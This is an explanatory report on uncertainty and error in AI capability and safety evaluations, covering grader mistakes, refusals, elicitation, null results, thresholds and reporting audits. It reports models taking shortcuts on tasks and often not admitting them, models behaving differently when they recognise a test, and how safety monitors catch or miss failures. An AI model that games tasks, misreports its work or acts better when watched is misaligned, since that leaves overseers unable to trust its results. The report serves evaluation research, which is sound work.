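METR normally counts these runs as failures, which gives the much narrower of the two intervals, 5 to 40 hours. That rule assumes that a model that took a shortcut couldn't have done the task properly. The interval doesn't reflect uncertainty about this assumption, so a reader who saw only that row would think METR knew far more than it did. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement.

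To find shortcuts, evaluators have to read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. AISI reviews them by hand for its published capability tests, and also uses an AI monitor to search large numbers of them. It tested the monitor on cases that people had already found, to see how many it missed. If a monitor catches 80% of such cases and finds shortcuts in 4% of runs, the true rate is probably about 5%. It may be higher, because the cases people found are likely to be the more obvious ones. Evaluators can't rely on asking the model instead, since AISI found that models often didn't admit to shortcuts.

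A developer might report, "An AI monitor read all 350 successful transcripts and two people read 100 of them. We found ten shortcuts. The score is 70% if the shortcuts count as successes and 68% if they count as failures."

### Wrong answer keys and grader mistakes

A grader can lower a score by rejecting correct work that lacks details the task never mentioned, or raise it by checking too little and accepting incomplete work. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a test with 731 public coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review, and AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the test) broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the test.

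The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14 points of that score came from broken tasks. The pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Anyone with the result for each task could calculate the exact rate.

Reviewers have to check successes as well as failures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Such an audit finds correct answers that the grader rejected but is less likely to find wrong answers that it accepted, so the corrections mostly raise the score. CORE-Bench had flaws that could lower or raise scores. An Anthropic researcher found that its grader rejected correct answers because of rounding, and *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026)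 found that in the test's easier versions, files supplied with the tasks often contained the answer.

For automatic graders, the International Network's guidance recommends a comparison with human judgements on a representative sample. Authors can use the results to correct the score. Let $s$ be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the model's true accuracy is $p$, the grader will give it a score of

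$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose that people grade 200 of the model's answers and judge 140 correct and 60 wrong. The grader accepted 133 of the 140 (95%) and 6 of the 60 (10%). The score of 70% then becomes

$$p = \frac{0.70 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} = 70.6\%$$

The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel here, but a weaker model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 35.5%. The same grader would also shrink the measured gap between any two models to 85% of its real size. If the grader is an AI model that favours one model's style, $s$ and $f$ differ between models, so people have to grade a sample of each model's answers.

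The correction has a standard uncertainty of about 2.0 points, because $s$ and $f$ come from only 200 answers. Readers can calculate all of this if the report includes one sentence: "People who did not know the grader's verdicts judged 200 randomly chosen answers, and the grader accepted 133 of the 140 they judged correct and 6 of the 60 they judged wrong."

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that faulty answer keys do even more damage to tests of whether an agent knows when it is right. An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the Princeton researchers behind the comment used only verified tasks from a customer-service test, almost every agent's results on this measure improved.

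### The answer format

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the organisation SecureBio, asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. It exists in two formats. In the single-answer format, the model picks one correct option. In the multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends, the model has to identify every correct statement and gets no credit for a partly correct set. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the results of two OpenAI models:

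| Model | Single answer | Multiple response |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

OpenAI's report on o3 gave the scores for the single-answer format, in which o3 seemed to have no more knowledge of practical virology than o1. In the recommended format, o3 scored 9 points higher than o1.

Guessing is one reason the multiple-response format is harder. A random guess among five options is right one time in five, but random true-or-false guesses on five statements are all right only one time in 32. The single-answer format also requires a model to identify only one correct statement, so it gets no extra credit if it can judge the others correctly too.

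The tie at 59% is poor evidence that the two models were equally capable. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer format may have saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. That is plausible, but 59% is well below 100%, and chance could also have hidden a modest difference. OpenAI's report also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole contrast. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

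Authors can't convert scores from one format to the other, because the loss varies by model: o1 lost 24 points and o3 lost 15. The format also affects comparisons with people. Virology experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions in the multiple-response format, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model Beam scored 52% in the same format, so those two scores can be compared fairly, but comparing a single-answer score of 59% with the experts' 21.1% would exaggerate the model's lead.

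Two sentences would have supplied the missing information for o3: "We used the single-answer format, but the experts' score comes from the multiple-response format, which is harder. The two scores are therefore not comparable."

### Weak elicitation

A model scores below its ability if the tester gives it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens a model could use on each cybersecurity task. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Around 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve.

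A low token limit also biases comparisons between models, because newer models gain more from a higher limit. Across the past year's models, the estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low limit can therefore lead readers to underestimate both the latest model's capabilities and the rate of progress.

AISI recommends testing at several token limits and plotting the scores. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit, the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, as it did for every model on the health test HealthBench, more tokens would probably raise the score very little.

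A flat curve doesn't rule out bias from other parts of the elicitation, such as the scaffold. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the developers' own scaffolds did no better than METR's for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Even a check that finds no gain is worth publishing, because it makes a large bias from that cause less likely for the models and tasks tested.

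A report could include, for example, "The model scored 61%, 70% and 73% with limits of 1, 5 and 25 million tokens per item. The score was still rising at the highest limit, so the model's best possible score is probably above 73%. Using a second scaffold changed the scores by at most 2 points."

### Refusals counted as inability

Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and most graders mark a refusal as a wrong answer. This lowers the score of a model that knows the answer but won't give it. Suppose the 500 trials of the 100-item test include 350 correct answers, 135 wrong ones and 15 refusals. The raw score is 70%. Leaving out the refusals gives 350/485, or 72%. If the model had answered all 15 correctly, it would have scored 73%.

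The true figure must lie between 70% and 73%. The 72% is right only if the model would have done as well on the refused items as on the rest, which is doubtful because models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* advises readers of its pathogen test to consider accuracy without refusals alongside raw accuracy and the refusal rate. Readers can use raw accuracy to judge what ordinary users get, but they also need the upper figure to judge what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

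Evaluators can narrow the range by testing a version of the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. Evaluators also need to read transcripts, because a search for typical refusal phrases won't find a deliberately vague answer. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* treats refusals and faulty tool use as problems with the quality of a test, separate from limits in the model's ability. A report could say, "The model refused 15 of 500 trials. We counted these as failures; otherwise, the score would be at most 73%."

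### Faulty or degraded serving

Most evaluators send their questions to a company that runs the model on its own servers, and faults there usually lower the score. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on the same open models through different providers. Some providers rejected requests because there were too many, returned empty answers, or cut answers off early. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through the best providers and below 40% through the worst, according to The Decoder. Epoch deliberately counted errors as failures in this experiment, but in its usual tests it tries to resolve them before publishing a score.

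Evaluators can easily correct errors that leave a trace, such as empty or shortened answers, by counting them and running those trials again. Faults that produce no error message are harder to find. For example, a provider may compress a model to save money, which can change its answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a provider's name for a model doesn't prove which version the provider is running.

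The International Network's guidance suggests using the exploratory set to check that results roughly match published scores. That check is weak with only five items, because a correctly served model with 80% accuracy gets three or fewer right 26% of the time, and a badly served one with 40% accuracy gets three or more right 32% of the time. The tuning set is large enough for a more useful check. A match also doesn't prove that everything works, because the published score may have its own biases.

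Authors can at least write, "We used the developer's own service between 3 and 7 November. Ten trials returned no answer, and seven of those passed when we repeated them. On 200 public items, the model scored within 2 points of the developer's figure. We could not confirm which version the service was running."

### Behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test

A test result applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there as it did in the test. Some models recognise when they are being tested, and this may change what they do. A model that behaves better during a test will look safer than it is. The effect on ability scores is less clear.

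*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. One group found that when openly available models mentioned being tested, their answers changed little. Another found that such mentions made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and a third found that reasoning about being tested reduced hidden rule-breaking. These studies used different models and tests, so the size of the effect in one can't be used to correct the results of another.

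A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions doesn't show how often it recognises one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker when it recognises a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. According to the paper, no earlier method could both identify each case of recognition and keep such mentions rare. The International Network's guidance describes measuring unmentioned recognition as an open line of research.

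Evaluators can check how realistic their tests are by comparing them with records of real use, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) does. This helps them separate signs of testing in the task itself from signs in its surroundings. They can make the surroundings more realistic, but some tasks will still look like tests because nobody gives them to models in practice. A report could state, for example, "The model mentioned being tested in 2% of transcripts. When asked, it classified 40% of our scenarios and 10% of real conversations as tests. We do not know how this affected its behaviour."

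### The complete budget

The developer can now put these checks together for the 100-item test:

| Source | What the developer found | Effect on the score of 70% (points) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items and luck | 100 items, five runs | Standard error 4.0 | Estimate |
| Grader mistakes | People graded 200 answers | +0.6, standard uncertainty 2.0 | Correct |
| Serving faults | Seven of ten repeated trials passed | +1.4 | Correct |
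| Prompt tuning | Developer tuned on other items | 0 | Avoid |
| Items in training data | Six items, passed every time | −6 to 0 | Bound |
| Shortcuts | Ten successful trials | −2 to 0 | Bound |
| Refusals | 15 trials | 0 to +3 | Bound |
| Token limit | Five times as many tokens added 3 points | At least +3 | Bound on one side |
| Test recognition | Model identified many scenarios as tests | Unknown | Disclose |

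Authors can correct a bias numerically when they can compare the affected results with something better, such as human judgements or a repeated trial. If they know which results it affected but not what those results would otherwise have been, they can only put a limit on its size. For example, the six leaked items can have added at most 6 points. If authors can't identify the affected results, they can only disclose the problem. This applies to test recognition, leaked items that a search missed, undetected shortcuts, and uncertainty about which model version a provider's label refers to.

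The two corrections raise the score to 72%. Given the bounds on errors from training data, shortcuts and refusals, the score could be anywhere from 64% to 75% before random error is included. The items and the grader have a combined uncertainty of 4.5 points, and adding 1.96 times that at each end widens the range to 55% to 84%, compared with the original interval of 62% to 78%. The wider range is close to a worst case, in the spirit of Eisenhart's rule. If the developer followed the GUM and treated each bounded error as equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the result would be about 60% to 79%.

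Neither range includes the effect of the token limit, because both describe what the model achieves with 5 million tokens per item. A reader who wants to know the most the model could achieve should treat the score as an underestimate. The ranges also exclude the effect of test recognition, which is unknown. Leaving that row out of the table would suggest an effect of zero, so the developer should keep the row and say that the ranges exclude this effect.

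More work can turn a bound into a correction, but the correction may be less precise. Suppose the developer writes 100 new items to measure contamination, and the model scores 4 points lower on them. Each set of items has a standard error of 4.0 points, so the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points. A correction of −4 with a standard uncertainty of 5.7 is less precise than the existing bound of −6 to 0. Measuring an effect this small would take far more than 100 new items. New items would help mainly if the developer suspected that the search of the training data had missed many leaks.

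## Reporting that a dangerous capability or behaviour was not found

Developers often base a claim of safety on a **null result**, meaning that testers looked for a dangerous ability or behaviour and did not find it. A null result needs a confidence interval as much as a score does. "The model never leaked a password in our tests" could describe three trials or three million, and a company about to give the model its passwords needs to know how many trials were run.

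### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose that a model does something harmful with probability $p$ on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

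The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The usual formula for a proportion would wrongly give a standard error of zero in every row, as it does for perfect scores on small tests. One failure in 100 trials raises the limit only from 3.0% to 4.7%. Zero failures and one failure therefore give similar information about the rate, although one failure also proves that the behaviour can happen.

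The upper limit on the failure rate matters because people use models far more often than any test can. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 trials will find no failures about 90% of the time. A million uses of the same kind would then produce about 1,000 failures, or 30,000 if the true rate were at the 3.0% limit. If the testers chose unusually difficult prompts, ordinary use will produce fewer failures. People who attack a model may cause failures more often than the testers did, because they can keep using whichever prompt works.

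The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If their monitor catches only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 100 trials with no detected failures is 3.7% instead of 3.0%. And if weak prompts or tools kept the model from performing as well as it can, the limit applies only to the model under those conditions.

### Repeated trials on one prompt

A hundred trials on a single prompt give an upper limit of 3.0% for that prompt. They count as only one observation about other prompts, so the upper limit there is 95%.

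Most tests use somewhere between one prompt and a hundred. Suppose testers write ten prompts, run each ten times and see no failures. If the choice of prompt makes no difference to the model's behaviour, the 100 trials are independent and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0%. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the repeats add no information and the limit is 26%. With the correlation of 0.71 from the 100-item example, the design effect is 7.4, so the 100 trials are equivalent to about 13.5 independent ones and the limit is about 20%.

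The testers can't estimate the correlation from their own results, because all 100 trials had the same outcome. They can use an estimate from a similar test that did produce failures, or they can count prompts instead of trials and report 26%. Counting prompts is safe whatever the correlation is, if the prompts are a random sample of the kind that matters. Ten rewordings of one request are not such a sample and should count as little more than one prompt.

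### No significant difference and no important difference

Some tests for dangerous capabilities compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. A null result here means that the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. It doesn't establish that the model gave no help worth worrying about, though readers easily take it that way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful experiment that shows how much these two claims can differ.

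The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, with no instruction except on safety. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

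Before the experiment, the researchers registered success at all three core tasks as their one primary outcome. The tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
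| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

On the primary outcome, the AI group did slightly worse, but the difference isn't significant. The interval includes both a 76% reduction in the success rate and a 2.6-fold increase. In absolute terms, it runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. With only nine successes in total, readers can't tell whether the assistant is useless or doubles the number of novices who finish.

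The experiment was too small because its designers expected more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the experiment had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues report these figures and that they lowered the standard for virus production after the experiment ended but before they knew who was in which group.

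The secondary results suggest some benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but participants had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so these results are not independent of each other. The only significant difference in success rates, for growing cells, excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions. Access to AI could have affected who kept coming, which would make the remaining groups less comparable. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several outcomes.

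After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks. It gave an estimated 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the AI models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This describes the results for these 153 people, but it is too strong as a claim about the AI models because the interval includes a 2.6-fold increase, which would be substantial.

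To show that a difference is too small to matter, researchers need an **equivalence test**. They decide beforehand on a margin, the largest effect they would regard as unimportant, and claim "no important difference" only if the whole interval lies within it. With dangerous capabilities, only an increase is a concern, so only the upper end of the interval has to be below the margin. The upper end for Hong and colleagues' primary result was 2.62, so it would have passed with a margin of a threefold increase but failed with a twofold one. They set no margin, and nobody can fairly choose one now that the result is known.

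The size of an experiment follows from the margin. Suppose that AI really makes no difference and that a share $p$ of both groups succeeds. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln 2)^2} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

people. At the internet group's 6.6%, that is about 460 in each group, six times as many as took part. An easier set of tasks would need fewer, because the second factor shrinks as $p$ grows.

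Even a larger experiment would have tested only mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### When there is a threshold

Many developers have promised to take extra precautions once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a **capability threshold**. When a report claims that a model is below the threshold, the upper end of the score's interval matters more than the score itself. Suppose that the threshold is 75% on the 100-item test. The model scored 70%, but its interval runs from 62% to 78%, so the test hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold. Most biases that lower a score, such as refusals and a tight token limit, would also mean that the model's true ability is closer to the threshold than its score is.

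Often the threshold is the performance of human experts, which someone also had to measure. Say that a model scores 50% with a standard error of 4 points, and a group of experts scores 60% with a standard error of 5. A report that treats the experts' 60% as exact would put the model's upper end at 58% and declare it weaker than an expert. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of

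$$\sqrt{4^2 + 5^2} = 6.4$$

points, and its interval runs from 23 points below the experts to 3 points above them. A small or poorly motivated group of experts may also score lower than experts could, and no interval includes that bias. In the Hong experiment, the comparison group's success rate of 6.6% has a 95% interval of its own, from about 3% to 15%.

Some reports leave out the human comparison. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that the new model was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, which makes the model look better by comparison. The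 expert scores still affect how readers should interpret the results, because scoring clearly below experts is a common reason for ruling out a risk.

Developers also have to fix the criterion before anyone sees the results, since otherwise they can always find a reason why the latest score is not high enough. In the reporting checklist *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would prove their conclusions wrong. Reed and colleagues found no concrete statement of this in any of the three reports they examined.

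### Why METR's intervals are so wide

METR's time horizons show how a test can lose its ability to rule out dangerous capabilities just as models become capable enough to worry about. METR fits a curve to how a model's chance of success falls as software tasks get longer, and estimates the time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails.

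METR's suite had few tasks left that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, could not solve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. METR has strong evidence from the short tasks about the lower limit of the model's ability, but much less about the upper limit because, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains, the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

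A model that passes all five of the longest tasks could still have a true success rate as low as 55% on tasks like those, by the same formula that gives the limit for zero failures. Its time horizon could be only a little longer than those tasks, or ten times as long.

Only more long tasks can lower the upper end of the interval. METR already runs each task six times, and more runs would add little, for the same reason as with the LeetCode problems. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But in March METR (2026) noted that no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is far longer than any task it had attempted. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has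 carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Whether such an interval is narrow enough depends on the threshold. If a developer had promised extra precautions at 4 hours, Opus 4.6 would clearly have passed the threshold. If the threshold were 40 hours, a full working week, the interval would be too wide to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached it, even though the estimate was only 12 hours.

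The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. METR treats its figures for how long people take as exact, though some are averages of a few attempts and others are experts' guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that allowing for this widens the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the time horizons by 28 to 47%. The rate at which time horizons double over successive models changes by less than 10% in every variation. A claim about the trend is therefore better supported than a claim that one model's time horizon is below a fixed number of hours.

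A margin of "a factor of ten below the threshold" can stand for very different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take to do it. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

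### Thresholds without a number

Other thresholds are written in words. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used two for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the first, CB-1, because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached the second, CB-2, which requires the model to be able to replace the rare experts whose absence holds back the development of new weapons.

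That admission is useful, but without a score that corresponds to CB-2, readers can't calculate how far below it the model is. The November system card for Mythos 5.2 gave more figures, several of which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have put it above.

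A threshold described in words may be the best anyone can do for an ability as broad as replacing an expert. Anthropic could still have said in advance that, for instance, a feasibility score of 6 from any team would trigger the stricter precautions. Experts could then have argued about whether 6 was the right number before the results came in.

An estimate doesn't settle whether a numerical threshold has been reached when its uncertainty interval includes the threshold. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic set another threshold at the point where using its own AI doubles its usual rate of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its models had not reached it. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate from benchmark scores that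 progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After taking other evidence into account, METR gave a best guess of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

Both ranges include the threshold, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from the result. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had already been crossed, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic maintained in its November system card that it had not. Part of the disagreement may be about whether to count only the speed-up due to AI. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, and the uncertainty range around that figure would still include 2.

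METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic or its critics are right. Anthropic needs the precautions if it has to prove that it is below the threshold, but can go without them if critics have to prove that it is above. A developer should settle who has the burden of proof in advance, along with the threshold itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR found most informative, which leaves readers with less evidence.

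Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for both AI research and new weapons. After a revision, readers need the verdict under both the old and new wording so that they can tell whether any change in the verdict comes from the model or the revised threshold.

### How tight the limit has to be

No developer could release a model if every release required proof of safety, because no finite number of trials can bring the upper limit on the failure rate to zero. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million independent trials without a failure. Experiments with people are even less practical, because at the success rates in the Hong experiment, ruling out even a 10% relative increase in success would take about 24,500 people in each group.

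This is a good argument against a single strict standard for all risks. It doesn't excuse leaving the limit out, since calculating $3/n$ costs nothing. How low the limit has to be should depend on how much harm a failure would do. If people will make $N$ requests of the tested kind and could tolerate at most $F$ failures among them, the failure rate must be below $F/N$, and the number of clean trials needed is about

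$$n = \frac{3N}{F}$$

With a million requests and some invented tolerances, this gives:

| Failure | Tolerable number in a million requests | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| A rude reply | 30,000 | 100 |
| A deleted file that the user can restore | 100 | 30,000 |
| Substantial help with a weapon that could kill thousands | Fewer than 1 | More than 3 million |

A hundred trials are enough for the first row. Thirty thousand automated trials are possible but expensive, and writing enough different prompts may be hard.

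Safeguards can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the developer adds a monitor that blocks harmful actions. If the model does nothing harmful in 300 trials, its failure rate is below 1%. If the monitor catches all of 300 failures that the testers stage, its miss rate is also below 1%. The rate of failures that get past the monitor is the product of these two rates, so it is below 1 in 10,000. Testing the model alone would take 30,000 trials to establish the same limit. Because each 1% limit could be wrong 5% of the time, the confidence in the product is at least 90% instead of 95%. The staged failures must be as hard to catch as real ones, which is difficult to arrange when the model has never produced a real one.

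For the last row, no realistic test would be enough, so a developer who cites a clean test as proof of safety is overclaiming. A claim of safety has to rest partly on other evidence, such as how well safeguards withstand attack or whether the person would still lack materials and skills that a model can't supply. A developer can also act as though the threshold had been reached. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 was below CB-2 but, given its uncertainty, released it with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

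## What AI developers report and what reporting standards ask for

To use the methods in the earlier sections, readers need the testers to report how many items and runs there were, which settings they used, and how much the scores varied. Public records of AI test results usually lack some of these facts. Several organisations have published rules for reporting them, but most of the rules are voluntary.

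### An audit of 102,000 results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) audited how much information is missing from public AI test results. The researchers combined public databases and leaderboards into one collection of about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They sorted the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model on one benchmark with one scoring rule, and checked whether each entry included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, these were only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For tests of agents, they also included the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits.

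At least one of these settings was missing from 96.5% of the entries, the maximum number of tokens from 95.6%, and the temperature from 93.9%. No entry for an agent test included the plan or the limits. These settings can change which model scores higher. DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B at the recommended temperatures but lost to it at a temperature of zero.

Developers gave less detail than independent evaluators. The collection had results from both the model's developer and an independent evaluator for 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark. The independent evaluators' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

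These figures describe database entries, which may omit details in the original publication. If a developer states the temperature in an appendix but a leaderboard lists only the score, the audit counts the temperature as missing. The same limitation applies to the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation Reuel and colleagues looked for, or three of 28 fields. The source they used for most of that documentation had records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The audit is therefore better evidence of what readers can find in public databases than of what developers wrote down.

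The 96.5% also doesn't measure how many results lack error bars. An entry counts as complete if it reports both basic settings and incomplete if it lacks either one, such as temperature, whether or not it gives a confidence interval. Even a complete entry may not allow an exact repeat, because the basic settings don't include the random seed or the hardware.

One of the paper's examples shows that a vague label can prevent readers from calculating the correct interval themselves. The claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, refers to MATH-500, a selection of 500 of them. With 500 problems and one trial each, the Wilson interval runs from 98.3% to 99.8%. A reader who assumed that the score came from the full test of 5,000 problems would calculate an interval of 99.1% to 99.6%, which is less than a third as wide.

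### When two organisations test the same model

Independent repetition can reveal errors that a developer missed, but it is rare. Reuel and colleagues found results from only one party for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. Developer-only results were most common for agent tests (15.1%) and general tests (12.5%), and least common for safety tests (0.8%).

When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores often disagreed. In 94 of the 181 such groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues chose. They also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, which is a share of all the roughly 900 combinations with results from more than one party. Many of those combinations probably had no two scores on the same metric to compare.

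The threshold is the same for tests of every size, so chance alone will push some scores past it. Suppose two organisations each run the same model once, with identical settings, on the 100-item test from the earlier example. Each score has a standard deviation of 2.4 points for those items, so the difference has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The difference will exceed 5 points about 15% of the time. With 1,000 items of the same kind, it would almost never do so.

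Chance would produce disagreements in half of the groups only if a typical test had about 20 items, so most of the disagreements probably come from differences in the set-up, such as the scaffold or the token limit. These differences can move a score by 10 points or more. Readers can seldom tell which difference was responsible, because the database lacks the settings that would explain it.

### Three model reports from 2025

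Developers describe their safety tests in most detail in the model reports, or **system cards**, that they publish when they release a model. Reed and colleagues used STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, to assess the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, and all three authors then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

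| Model report | Most criteria that any one test met at least partly |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three companies used some version of the virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for its results. It omitted the human experts' scores, which the other two reports included. As a result, none of the three reports gave readers enough information to judge both how precise the model's score was and whether it was high compared with experts' scores.

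The companies could fix much of this by copying each other's reporting practices. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and fully describing the elicitation.

Other reports probably have worse omissions, because Reed and colleagues chose these three for their detail. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, or one with too little information to assess. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether STREAM has changed anything.

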